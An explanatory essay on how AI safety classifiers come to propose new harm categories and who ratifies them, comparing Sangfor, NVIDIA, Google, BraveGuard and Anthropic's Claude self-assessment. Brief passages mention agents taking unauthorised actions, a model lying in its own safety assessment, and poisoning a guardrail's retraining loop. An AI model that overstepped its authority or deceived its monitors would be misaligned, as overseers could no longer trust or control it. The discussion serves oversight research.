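# Who Ratifies New Harm Categories Proposed by AI Safety Classifiers

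## What harm categories are and what follows from a label

A safety classifier is a model that labels content or conversations as harmful or not, usually with a category of harm. Companies use these models, often called "guardrails" or "guard models", to check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The classifier works from a list of harms that somebody wrote. Eventually it encounters harms that are not on the list, and some newer systems identify these and suggest additions. Someone then has to decide whether to adopt each suggestion.

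Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has run such a system since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company finds gaps in its guardrail. Customers report most of them. A bank, for example, finds that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling, a subject missing from its training. The system also groups conversations that differ from the training data. Once a group has 30 members, the company's security staff judge whether it marks a new harm category, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. If they call it a new harm, software writes the training examples, and an updated guardrail is ready within 16 to 24 hours. The process takes about two hours of human work. The staff therefore decide in a single step that some conversations belong together and that customers' chatbots should refuse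 them.

### Categories, taxonomies and policies

A harm category is a named class of harm with a definition of what it includes and excludes. Much of the difficulty is in defining what to exclude. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that grades chatbots on safety, has unusually explicit definitions. Its Suicide and Self-Harm category covers encouragement of self-injury and disordered eating but leaves out smoking and extreme sports, where self-harm is not the aim. Its Defamation category covers damaging falsehoods about living people and exempts falsehoods about people who died at least 25 years ago. Neither clause covers falsehoods about someone who died ten years ago, so whoever labels the content has to decide such cases.

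The name "harm category" is also slightly misleading. Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD in separating a hazard (a potential source of harm) from the harm itself, and both from risk, which combines the probability of an event with its severity. They sort hazardous content but don't estimate whether anyone gets hurt. A "self-harm" label on a conversation likewise describes what the text contains, not what happened to the person who typed it.

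A taxonomy is the list of categories, with their definitions and order. A policy is the set of rules for handling content in each category. Two companies can share a taxonomy but have opposite policies. For example, one can block sexual content while the other sells it. AILuminate allows for this by treating sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial, electoral) as "contextual" hazards, which a tester can leave out.

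Some taxonomies have a residual, or "Other", class for items that seem harmful but fit no listed category. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue of 26 taxonomies, includes a list of 20 tags from a project that probed Anthropic's models for harmful behaviour, and one of the tags is "Other". A residual class that keeps growing suggests that the list is missing a category. Without a residual class, an unfamiliar harm tends to be put in the nearest category or under "safe", where it is much harder to find.

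When a classifier or the software around it suggests a category for such items, that category is only proposed until somebody with authority ratifies it. Ratification is the decision to add the category to the taxonomy with stated consequences. At Sangfor the security staff ratify categories, although Ming and colleagues call this confirming a trigger.

### Fixed lists and written rules

The older kind of classifier learns its categories in training. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, in which small models for ordinary processors were trained on roughly 97,000 prompts. The classifier gives each of its seven categories a separate score and flags a category when its score passes a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. To add an eighth category, the developers would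 have to find examples, label them and train again.

The newer kind reads its categories every time it runs. The instruction template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) shows the mechanism: it tells the model to check a message against a safety policy, leaves a slot for the list of categories, and asks for the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, where the answer is "unsafe", the names of the violated categories. Whoever fills the slot sets the taxonomy. (Developers call the text in the slot a policy. Mostly it is a taxonomy, since it defines categories and leaves the consequences to other software.)

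*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard model with 28 built-in categories. Its instructions list these categories only by name, because the model learned their meanings in training. An operator can add a category at run time by supplying a name and a written description, and can widen or narrow an existing category the same way. To make the model follow these descriptions, the developers had another model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on an example. The guard model then had to follow the rule even when it conflicted with what it had previously learned to treat as harmful.

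Ant Group's guard model, which also handles images, relies on written rules even more heavily. According to *SingGuard* (2026), it compares the content with each active rule and returns a verdict and the rule that the content breaks. It may label risks that the rules do not cover as "safe", so adding or deleting a rule can quickly change what it allows. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a more modest arrangement in which each request specifies which categories are active and how sensitive the model should be. A bank might watch for data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site might turn off political filtering.

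The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues say that users can swap the taxonomy in Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, whereas *SingGuard* classes it as having a fixed list. Both descriptions are probably fair, because the list is text that users can replace, but a model trained mostly on one list may not follow another very well.

For ratification, the important difference is time. Under Sangfor's earlier manual process, the security team found a threat, analysts sorted it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained the guardrail. Each threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks, and the team got through three or four a month. This was a drawback, and there is no sign that anyone intended the delay as a review, but several people handled every new category and any of them could ask whether it was a good idea. With a classifier that takes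 written rules as input, one person can write a paragraph defining a new category and switch it on the same afternoon, so an organisation that wants a pause for review now has to add one deliberately.

Writing the paragraph is easy, but the model may still misapply it. On a test with newly added e-commerce rules, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of violations the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. When the new text widened or narrowed existing categories, F1 fell to 0.75 and precision to 0.65, so about one flag in three was wrong. *SingGuard* reports an accuracy of 0.74 under changed rules, up from 0.65 for its base model.

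General-purpose models do not reliably benefit from a written list of categories either. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of safety classifiers, tested four general-purpose models on sorting harmful requests from harmless ones, once with a one-line instruction and once with a longer prompt containing the benchmark's 11 categories. Three did worse with the longer prompt, including GPT-5.2, which dropped from 93.9% to 89.8%. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 74.5% to 84.5%. The longer prompt also differed in other ways, so the list may not have caused the drops.

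### Why the lists differ

Current taxonomies differ in how many categories they have, and differ more in where the boundaries run. Besides the lists already introduced, the table includes *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1.5 million labelled examples for models that read images.

| Taxonomy | Source | Categories | Where fraud goes | Where gambling goes | Where suicide and self-harm go |
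|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Ghosh and colleagues | 12 | Nonviolent Crimes | not named | Suicide and Self-Harm |
| BELLS-O | Waibl and colleagues | 11 | Harmful Manipulation | not named | Self-Harm |
| YuFeng-XGuard | *YuFeng-XGuard* | 28 | Property Infringement, Economic Crimes | not named | Physical Health (self-harm), Mental Health (suicide) |
| SafeAtlas-VL | Wang and colleagues | 15, with 55 subcategories | Fraud or Deceptive Action | Risky Financial Practices | not named |

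SafeAtlas-VL has subcategories for traffic offences, lending and labour issues, but none for self-harm, sexual content or child abuse. It does include explicit nudity among the search phrases for finding images of "Sexism".

The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Waibl and colleagues wanted a balanced test, and they rejected existing taxonomies because they had more than 50 categories, left out harms, or gave cyberattacks several entries while combining assault, drug offences and harassment into one. They took three categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and derived the others from a review of earlier lists. Their "Illegal Activities" category covers unlawful acts that the other categories miss, so it partly serves as an "other" category.

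Training data also affects which categories a classifier uses. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven because some had too little public data to support a class and others were hard for a detector to tell apart. One merged category covers both ordinary explicit material and child sexual abuse material, with an instruction to always flag the latter at maximum severity.

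*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adopts most of an earlier list from MLCommons, an industry association, but drops "Specialized Advice" because it lacks a clear definition. The category remains in AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark. An open working group, made up mainly of researchers and engineers, chose its hazards by consensus. MLCommons has since extended the benchmark to more languages and to attacks on a model's safeguards, still with 12 categories. Sangfor's added categories include one that reflects a local concern, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which is not in any of the four lists in the table.

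These reasons concern testing, data, drafting and regulation. They may be good reasons, but they do not show that harm itself comes in 11 kinds, or 28. The categories also overlap. In the collection behind *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which has 15 categories, 35% of the unsafe examples fall into two or more. AILuminate avoids this problem by asking its human labellers whether a response is unacceptable under any category, without making them choose one. That works for a benchmark, but less well where different categories have different consequences.

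### What a label can set off

The mildest consequence of a label is being counted in a report. AILuminate turns labels on a chatbot's responses into a grade from Poor to Excellent, without directly affecting individual users. A label can also send a conversation to a human reviewer, and *YuFeng-XGuard* describes written explanations that the model can produce for reviewers. In live use, the label can block a question or an answer. The operator may set a separate threshold for each category, so that suspected weapons-making, for example, stops a conversation at a lower score than suspected bad language.

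Besides blocking content, the operator can close the person's account or refer the case to the authorities. US law makes reporting mandatory for one category. Online providers that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to the police. A guard model supplies a label and perhaps a score, and the operator's policy or the law determines what happens next.

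An error rate that is tolerable in a report can be intolerable when labels are used to act against accounts. Suppose 100 conversations in 100,000 belong to a new category, and the classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 1,089 flags, of which 999 are false. The total may still be useful as a rough count for analysts, who can correct for the error, but closing accounts on the basis of these flags would be indefensible. Accepting a category without specifying what consequence its label carries therefore leaves most of the decision unmade.

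### Four events that share a name

"A new category" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

A proposed category can be a known harm under a new name, which is easy to mistake for a discovery. The "illicit acts" category of da Cruz Filho and colleagues is AILuminate's "Nonviolent Crimes" relabelled. The same team extended its privacy category to include leaks of confidential corporate information, which they say no public standard covers. But *YuFeng-XGuard* lists a category for much the same harm, called "Commercial Secret". Whether that list is a standard is debatable, but the harm already had a name.

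A new harm category can come from splitting an existing one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* lists "Mental Health Crisis" and "Self-Harm" separately, where a coarser taxonomy might combine them. If an operator splits a category, the count for the old one drops immediately, even though nobody's behavior has changed.

A new category can describe an existing harm that the classifier missed. Gambling at Sangfor's bank is a clear example. People have gambled for millennia, and SafeAtlas-VL includes 18,731 requests in its gambling category, but Sangfor's guardrail wasn't trained on the subject and let gambling requests through. Once the category exists, its count rises from zero, and a careless reader of the chart will mistake this for an increase in gambling.

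Technology may also have made the harm possible. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a Japanese safety dataset, has a category for treating a chatbot as a human, which could not happen without chatbots. Such cases are rarer than they seem. One privacy taxonomy in Ai2's catalogue, based on 321 incidents, separates risks that AI creates from risks that AI makes worse. It counts phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the head, among the risks AI creates, although phrenology was already popular in the nineteenth century. AI makes it possible to apply phrenology cheaply to millions of photographs, and whether that is a new harm or a larger old one is a matter of judgement.

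If a change only renames or splits a harm category, the same conversations are flagged, although a split can attach new consequences to some of them. Adding a harm that was missed, or one that new technology has made possible, causes more conversations to be flagged, so people can no longer do something they could do before.

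## How a classifier comes to propose a category

A classifier with seven categories can return only those seven, or "safe". To add an eighth, people or software must collect the items that fit badly, decide which belong together, and name the group. Developers divide these jobs between software and people in different ways. At Sangfor, software collects and groups the conversations, and staff name the harm. NVIDIA's annotators identified the items that fit badly themselves and described them in their own words. A team at Google left nearly all of the work to a language model. Anthropic has its chatbot, Claude, label the harm in each conversation right after replying.

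### Distance from the training data

Sangfor's system, SESG (for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), searches for conversations unlike the ones the guardrail learned from. It first removes the standard audit wording that surrounds every conversation. An embedding model then turns the remaining text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. One minus the cosine gives a distance, and Ming and colleagues average this distance over the ten training examples nearest to the new conversation:

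$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $\phi(x)$ is its list of numbers, $N(x)$ is the set of its ten nearest training examples, and $s(x)$ is the novelty score.

Suppose someone asks a bank's chatbot how to size bets in a dice game. The ten nearest training examples are questions about budgeting and loan repayments. Five have a cosine of 0.6 with the new question and five have a cosine of 0.5, so the distances are 0.4 and 0.5, and the novelty score is 0.45. Another customer asks about overdraft fees, which the training data covers well. All ten neighbours have a cosine of 0.9, so the score is 0.1.

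Whether 0.45 is high depends on the threshold. Ming and colleagues score every training example against the rest of the training data and use the 99th percentile of those scores as the threshold. The original training set had about 200,000 records, so roughly 2,000 score above it. If the threshold is 0.3, the system keeps the dice question and drops the one about overdrafts. The threshold changes with each update. After an update on gambling, the training set contains gambling examples, so new questions about dice no longer look novel.

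The 1% cut-off lets through many ordinary conversations. Suppose customers hold 100,000 conversations in a day, of which 60 concern gambling, and 50 of those 60 score above the cut-off. If the other conversations resemble the training data, about 1,000 of them (1%) will also score above it, 20 for every gambling conversation that does. The true ratio may well be worse, because everyday customer traffic may not look much like the training data. Sangfor's security staff produced most of that data to meet clients' requirements and supplemented it with public safety benchmarks.

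Clustering makes this pool usable by grouping similar conversations. The 1,000 stray conversations concern hundreds of subjects, but the 50 about gambling form a group that exceeds the 30-member minimum for staff review. A group's size doesn't show whether it is harmful, though. If the bank launches a mortgage that day and 200 customers ask about it, their questions form a larger group than the gambling conversations do. Ming and colleagues call this benign drift. The formula has no term for harm, so the staff have to judge which groups are harmful.

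When the staff confirm a harm, they also define it. Their document on gambling covers coaching in betting strategy, help with sizing stakes, help with cheating, and encouragement to gamble. It excludes discussion of gambling as a social phenomenon, analysis for regulators, and attempts to discourage gambling. The criterion is whether a text helps or encourages gambling, regardless of the words it uses. The staff attach at least 30 real examples to the document.

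Other language models then write roughly 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful. The harmless half stays close to the subject, such as a question about how banks can detect illicit flows of money, because otherwise the guardrail could pass its test by blocking every mention of betting. Another model checks the labels against the staff's definition. The new version goes live if it reaches an F1 score of 0.95 on the new harm and loses no more than five points on any earlier harm.

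This worked very well for gambling. The original guardrail caught 43% of the harmful requests in the test set and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. The retrained version caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. But the test set was built around the staff's definition, so the improvement shows that a small model can learn that definition quickly and doesn't show whether the definition is right.

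Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. Staff spent two hours in each round confirming the threat and preparing the evidence. The 15 threats were ones that people had already confirmed, and they included both new harm categories and disguised versions of old ones, so the figure doesn't measure how well SESG discovers harms. Ming and colleagues don't report how many clusters reached the staff or how many the staff rejected, so outsiders can't tell how often a high novelty score leads to a real category. Since customers report most of the gaps, the novelty score is there to find the harms that no customer has reported.

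Some evidence suggests that a search of this kind is needed. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when its detector flags an input as unusual. The detector never flagged dangerous safety advice, such as a tip to switch on the exhaust fan during a gas leak. The tip reads like ordinary household advice, but following it can ignite the gas. A measure based on meaning might do better, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because Ming and colleagues don't report separate results for their own score on those examples.

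The system could in principle retrain itself on every large cluster without human confirmation. Ming and colleagues deliberately keep that step, despite the extra work, because it keeps the evidence clean and makes the loop hard to poison. Without it, a prankster could send a few dozen odd but harmless conversations about one subject, and by the next day the guardrail might block that subject for everybody.

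At Sangfor, a "new harm category" is only a scenario that the training data had not covered, under one of ten fixed headings. The headings follow the content rules of the country where the product operates, and nothing in the pipeline can propose an eleventh.

### The "Other" box

A much simpler method is to have people put misfits in a residual class. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA, the chip maker, used one while building a dataset for training safety classifiers. Twelve annotators labelled 34,248 samples, each either a prompt alone or a prompt with a chatbot's response, using 12 core categories such as violence, harassment and illegal weapons. When an item seemed harmful but fitted none of the 12, the annotator chose "Other", then either picked from a supplementary list of harms that the taxonomy did not yet include, or described the hazard in free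 text and explained the choice.

The team later standardised these answers into nine additional categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademarks and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

Annotators show that the old list of harms has a gap, but whoever standardises their notes decides which categories fill it. Suppose three annotators write "phishing email", "pretends to be the bank" and "scam". Someone has to decide whether these are one harm or three, and whether pretending to be the bank belongs with fraud or with manipulation.

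The nine categories vary considerably in quality. An operator could write a workable rule about malware, but "Immoral/Unethical" could cover almost anything, much like "Other", and "Illegal Activity" must overlap with the core category for planning crimes. Most of the nine are familiar harms that NVIDIA's first list happened to leave out. The supplementary list suggests that its designers had foreseen some of them, so the annotators were partly choosing from candidates others had proposed.

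Even so, a guard model that NVIDIA trained on the data became better at telling safe from unsafe content when its instructions included the nine extra categories. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the test data, which contained phishing, malware and unauthorised advice that were not on the core list. Most of the general-purpose models in the BELLS-O tests did worse when given a list of categories, perhaps because they had not been trained to use one.

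The labelling scheme also let annotators mark an item "Needs Caution" when they could not decide whether it was harmful. This makes the residual class, "Other", more informative, because only doubt about what to call a harmful item points to a missing category. If annotators also used "Other" when they were unsure whether an item was harmful, the class might grow simply because they were seeing more borderline material.

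### A language model that writes the list

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to read more complaints than twelve annotators could and to write a taxonomy from scratch. They started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI, including serious anxiety about harm that had not yet happened.

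Two of the researchers checked this filter on 100 posts, 50 it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Fifteen of the kept posts did not belong and one of the rejected posts did, which gives a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. If the sample is typical, around 170,000 of the 575,000 kept posts are not about AI harms. The recall figure is inflated because the sample weighted the two groups equally, whereas the filter rejected roughly nine posts for each one it kept. One wrong rejection in 50, across some five million rejected posts, comes to about 100,000 missed complaints, which would put recall nearer 80%. Both estimates are shaky because they rest on a single post. Rowe and colleagues deliberately accepted the irrelevant posts because a stricter filter might throw out the unusual complaints they were looking for.

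The model then summarised each post in two or three sentences and extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". This gave 1.6 million concepts. The researchers had the model merge them repeatedly in batches of 200, removing duplicates and different wordings of the same idea, which left 43,000. They ranked these by the number of posts behind each one and put the top 20,000 into a single prompt, asking the model to arrange them in a two-level hierarchy. Each heading was to have two to eight subcategories, each with a definition covering its causes, its effects on users, and its boundaries with neighbouring categories.

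The model produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Eleven of the categories have exactly four subcategories and the twelfth has three. Harms are unlikely to divide so evenly, and the instructions allowed anything from two to eight subcategories, so the regularity probably reflects the model's tendency to write uniform lists. This does not show that the categories are arbitrary, but the number of entries cannot settle whether AI companies should recognise four kinds of privacy harm or six. Rowe and colleagues call the taxonomy a scouting tool and suggest comparing the output of different models and prompts to find out how much of it is an artefact.

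Rowe and colleagues also compared the new taxonomy with an expert list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 24 entries. Two researchers judged from the names and descriptions that the taxonomy fully covered 13 entries, partly covered eight, and missed three, including the centralisation of power and AI welfare and rights. Among the partial matches, it included cyberattacks but not weapons development, and the opacity of platforms but not the difficulty of interpreting models. Reddit users had written about some of the missing subjects, but too rarely for the taxonomy to include them. Rowe and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds well-documented harms. That seems too generous, because the taxonomy fully covers only just over half of the expert list.

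The new taxonomy split privacy, which the MIT list treats as one risk, into leaks of personal information, leaks of commercial secrets, training on people's data without their consent, and surveillance. It made unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay a separate category. It also included grief over the loss of an AI companion, for which Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

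The grief category has about 8,500 posts, more than half of them in three forums. Posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The reaction appeared in the data within days, much faster than experts revise a taxonomy. The timing also gives the category some independent support, because the model built it from the content of the posts without information about the product changes.

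This category would be of little use to a safety classifier, however, because the people posting were upset that a company had withdrawn a product, and labeling a conversation doesn't prevent that. The largest category, "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", applies to 45% of the posts and consists largely of routine complaints about software. Rowe and colleagues collected harms that people report suffering from AI, while a guardrail's list describes content that it should catch. Some proposals from Reddit, such as fake intimate images, would work as guardrail categories, and others call for a change to the product.

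*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) connects an automatic taxonomy directly to a classifier. Its guard models monitor computer-use agents, which are AI systems that open files, browse the web and run commands on a user's behalf. A search program starts with a few terms, such as "memory poisoning" and "data exfiltration", and retrieves research papers and security reports. It turns the relevant ones into taxonomy entries that each record the harm, how an attacker causes it, and why an agent fails to stop it. It also adds useful new terms from the documents to the next search. Other software converts the entries into tasks, an agent attempts them, and the labelled records of what it did become training data. The guard models' mistakes then guide another round.

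The method that Feng and colleagues describe includes no human review of new entries. On a benchmark of harmful agent behaviour, with GPT-5.5 driving the agent, the retrained guards averaged 82% accuracy, against 39% for existing commercial or freely available guard models. In these experiments the guards returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so an entry could change what a guard flags without appearing as a category that an operator could inspect and question. Sangfor's worry about poisoning applies here too, since a convincing but false security report could enter the training data. The damage would be limited in a research project, but an operator who used the same loop to guard customers' agents would be accepting new categories without anyone having decided to.

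### A model that labels its own conversations

Sangfor and NVIDIA both start with a list and look for what falls outside it. A capable general-purpose model may recognise a harm that its safety training never covered, and Anthropic has built a monitoring system that uses this ability. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation.

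The method takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to Anthropic's safety team.

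On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is another model working from written instructions, so these figures measure how well self-assessment, which takes less compute, reproduces that model's judgments. They don't directly measure how much harm self-assessment finds. Results also depend heavily on the model's capability. According to 凤凰网, in one test of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate.

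The most relevant experiment for new categories comes from Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that its researchers removed every example of cyberattacks, or of financial fraud, from the training data for self-assessment and then tested the model on the missing harm. The model caught almost as many cases as before, and its recall for fraud stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. Sangfor's much smaller guardrail caught 43% of gambling requests before it was trained on gambling. The two tests are too different for a close comparison, but they suggest that a large general model depends much less than a small guardrail on having seen examples of each category.

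But Claude, like any model trained on a large part of the written record, had learned a great deal about fraud, and removing fraud from one stage of training doesn't remove that knowledge. The experiment simulates a harm that a company forgot to list. A harm that nobody has yet described would be a harder test, but it is difficult to see how anyone could construct one in advance.

Flagging an unfamiliar harm is easier than naming it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's training rewarded the model for giving the correct category and subcategory, which implies a list of correct answers. A conversation that fits nothing on the list may therefore get the nearest label, as it would from an older classifier. The model's one-sentence explanations are a more promising source of new categories. If a reviewer reads 40 explanations under "fraud" and notices that 30 describe the same unfamiliar scheme, the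 reviewer has a basis for proposing a new category.

Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Much of what it found belongs to well-known categories. 凤凰网 reports that it detected more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. It also found attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models, and cases where Claude, working as an agent, took actions its user had not authorised. These unauthorised actions would fit awkwardly into a taxonomy of user requests, because the user had done nothing wrong.

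### What each route misses

Sangfor's novelty score is low whenever a conversation resembles any training example, harmless or harmful. If the training data contains plenty of sound advice about gas leaks, a dangerous tip on the same subject may have ten close neighbours and be scored as familiar. The method works best for harms that involve a new subject, as gambling did. It misses rare harms, however serious, because a group of 12 conversations never reaches the staff. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't detect a harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

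Annotators use the "Other" category only after deciding that an item is harmful. They will label a harm that looks innocent "safe", and "Other" will stay empty. They also see only the items they are given. NVIDIA's team drew its prompts from existing collections, so a kind of misuse that began after those collections closed could not appear, however well the category was designed.

Reddit has different gaps. Its users are younger, more male, more American and better educated than the general population, as Rowe and colleagues point out, and people can only complain about harms they know about. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, which helps to explain why the centralisation of power did so badly. The ranking step can also miss new harms early on. It discarded 23,000 of the 43,000 merged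 concepts because too few posts mentioned them, and a harm that has just begun will have few posts. BraveGuard's search similarly depends on published documents, so it can't find an attack until someone has written about it.

Self-assessment has an independence problem. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if a clever prompt has gotten the model to cooperate, the same model must then judge the conversation with that prompt still in its context. A separate classifier would at least not have taken part in the exchange. 凤凰网 adds that a model capable of deceiving users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. It also says that Claude learned the task from a stronger Anthropic model and inherits that model's blind spots.

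Anthropic's method of measuring the system makes such blind spots hard to find. If Claude flags a new harm and the stronger classifier doesn't, the comparison counts Claude's flag as a false positive. If both models miss the harm, the score is unaffected. A customer complaint, like the one from Sangfor's bank, could still reveal the harm.

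## When a cluster is a category

Clustering software asked for four groups will return four even if the data has no natural groups, and each will have a typical member that somebody can name. A language model asked for a taxonomy will likewise produce one. So the 30 conversations that reach Sangfor's security staff, or a heading that Gemini wrote for a few thousand Reddit posts, may mark a real pattern in what people do, or they may be artefacts of the embedding model, the wording of the prompt, or the month and customers sampled.

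Four tests help to tell the difference:

- **Recurrence.** The category reappears in new data and when a different model does the work.
- **Agreement.** People who have only the definition pick out the same cases.
- **Distinctness.** People can tell the category apart from the ones already on the list.
- **Prediction.** Membership predicts something that played no part in forming the group, such as an injury, a repeat of the behaviour, or the response to a remedy.

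### Recurrence and distinctness

Rowe and colleagues leave comparing different models to future work. Cost is no obstacle, since they spent about $127 on computing to build their 18-month taxonomy and assign every post to it. But repeating the same run would prove little, because they set the model's randomness to zero.

The nearest evidence comes from software engineering. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had five language models rebuild eight taxonomies that researchers had made by hand, mostly of bugs and coding errors. In one method, the model summarises the items and revises its list of categories batch by batch. In the other, software groups the items by their embeddings and the model names the groups. The first method recovered most of the human categories, scoring 0.87 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the five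 models. The embedding method scored 0.77 to 0.85.

That is encouraging, but Nakashima and colleagues gave both methods a target number of categories taken from the human taxonomy, and software that looks for unknown harms has no such taxonomy to match. Their measure also doesn't penalise surplus categories, and on one dataset the first method produced more than three times as many categories as the human researchers.

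The embedding method's categories were less distinct and often overlapped. Nakashima and colleagues attribute this to items that share a cause but few words. The same problem could arise with harmful conversations. A method that relies on surface similarity could group a threat with a news report about a threat, because they use much the same language, and separate two romance scams that have almost no phrases in common.

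The largest category in the Reddit taxonomy, "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", is also not very distinct. Rowe and colleagues explain that people describing some other harm are often frustrated as well, so the label tends to appear alongside others. Because frustration is a reaction to many harms, it is a poor candidate for a separate harm category.

### What an agreement figure measures

If two people read a definition and then sort the same cases differently, the definition doesn't pick out a category, whatever the software found. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because people sometimes agree by luck. Two people who label posts by tossing coins will agree half the time. Statisticians therefore use coefficients that compare the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

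$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck.

Rowe and colleagues report such a figure for the step in which the model assigned posts to categories. Two researchers examined 60 posts carrying 129 labels and judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. They gave the same verdict on 43 posts, or 71.7%, and the coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.645. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind that result:

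$$p_e = \frac{0.717 - 0.645}{1 - 0.645} = \frac{0.072}{0.355} \approx 0.20$$

Gwet's method therefore assumes that luck alone would have produced agreement on about one post in five.

Cohen's kappa, an older coefficient, is only 0.309 for the same verdicts, which implies a chance agreement of 59%. Kappa and Gwet's AC1 use different estimates of chance agreement. Suppose the researchers answered "all" 75% of the time, "some" 18% and "none" 7%, proportions that roughly fit both published figures. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.18² + 0.07²), and kappa uses that full 60% as its estimate. Gwet reasoned that people who keep giving the same answer are mostly recognising easy cases and only occasionally guessing. The AC1 formula divides the remaining 40%, the rate at which random answers would differ, by the number of possible answers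 minus one, which gives a chance agreement of 20%.

Rowe and colleagues emphasise AC1 because kappa can drop sharply when nearly every answer is the same. In another of their checks, the researchers agreed on 12 of 14 cases, yet kappa was zero. Their objection to kappa is fair, but the verdicts on the 60 posts were probably more varied, so the low kappa there is harder to dismiss.

Whichever coefficient one prefers, the figure comes from researchers checking labels the model had already chosen, and a plausible label is easy to accept. The figure doesn't show that two people with only the definitions would choose the same labels. It is also weak evidence about any single category, because 129 labels spread over 59 categories and subcategories leave about two for each. The researchers checked only the labels that a post had, so they couldn't measure how often the model left out a label the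 post needed.

NVIDIA's annotators labelled the items themselves, with at least three people per item, and Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of roughly 74%. How good that is depends on the labels they were choosing from. If they chose between "safe" and "unsafe", with half the items in each, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement would be 0.48. If they chose among 15 equally common labels, they would agree less than 7% of the time by chance, and the corrected figure would be about 0.72. So 74% isn't clearly better than Rowe's 71.7%, which comes from a different task. The NVIDIA team also standardised its nine additional categories after the labelling, so the 74% can't show whether people agree on what counts as a category such as "Manipulation".

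Nakashima and colleagues came closer to a proper test of agreement. They gave three language models a taxonomy and one item at a time, and each model chose a category without seeing the others' choices. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient. On the finest categories, it averaged between 0.49 and 0.65 for the machine-made taxonomies, depending on the method and the model that wrote them, and 0.585 for the human-made ones. Machine-made definitions may therefore be about as usable as human ones. But language models learn from much the same text and can misread a definition in the same way, so an operator would still want to repeat the test with people.

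### Why prediction matters most

A category can pass the first three tests and still be useless. For example, conversations with an even number of words appear in every dataset, reviewers will agree on which ones they are, and the definition is clearly distinct from that of fraud. But a reviewer can infer nothing else about a conversation from its having an even number of words.

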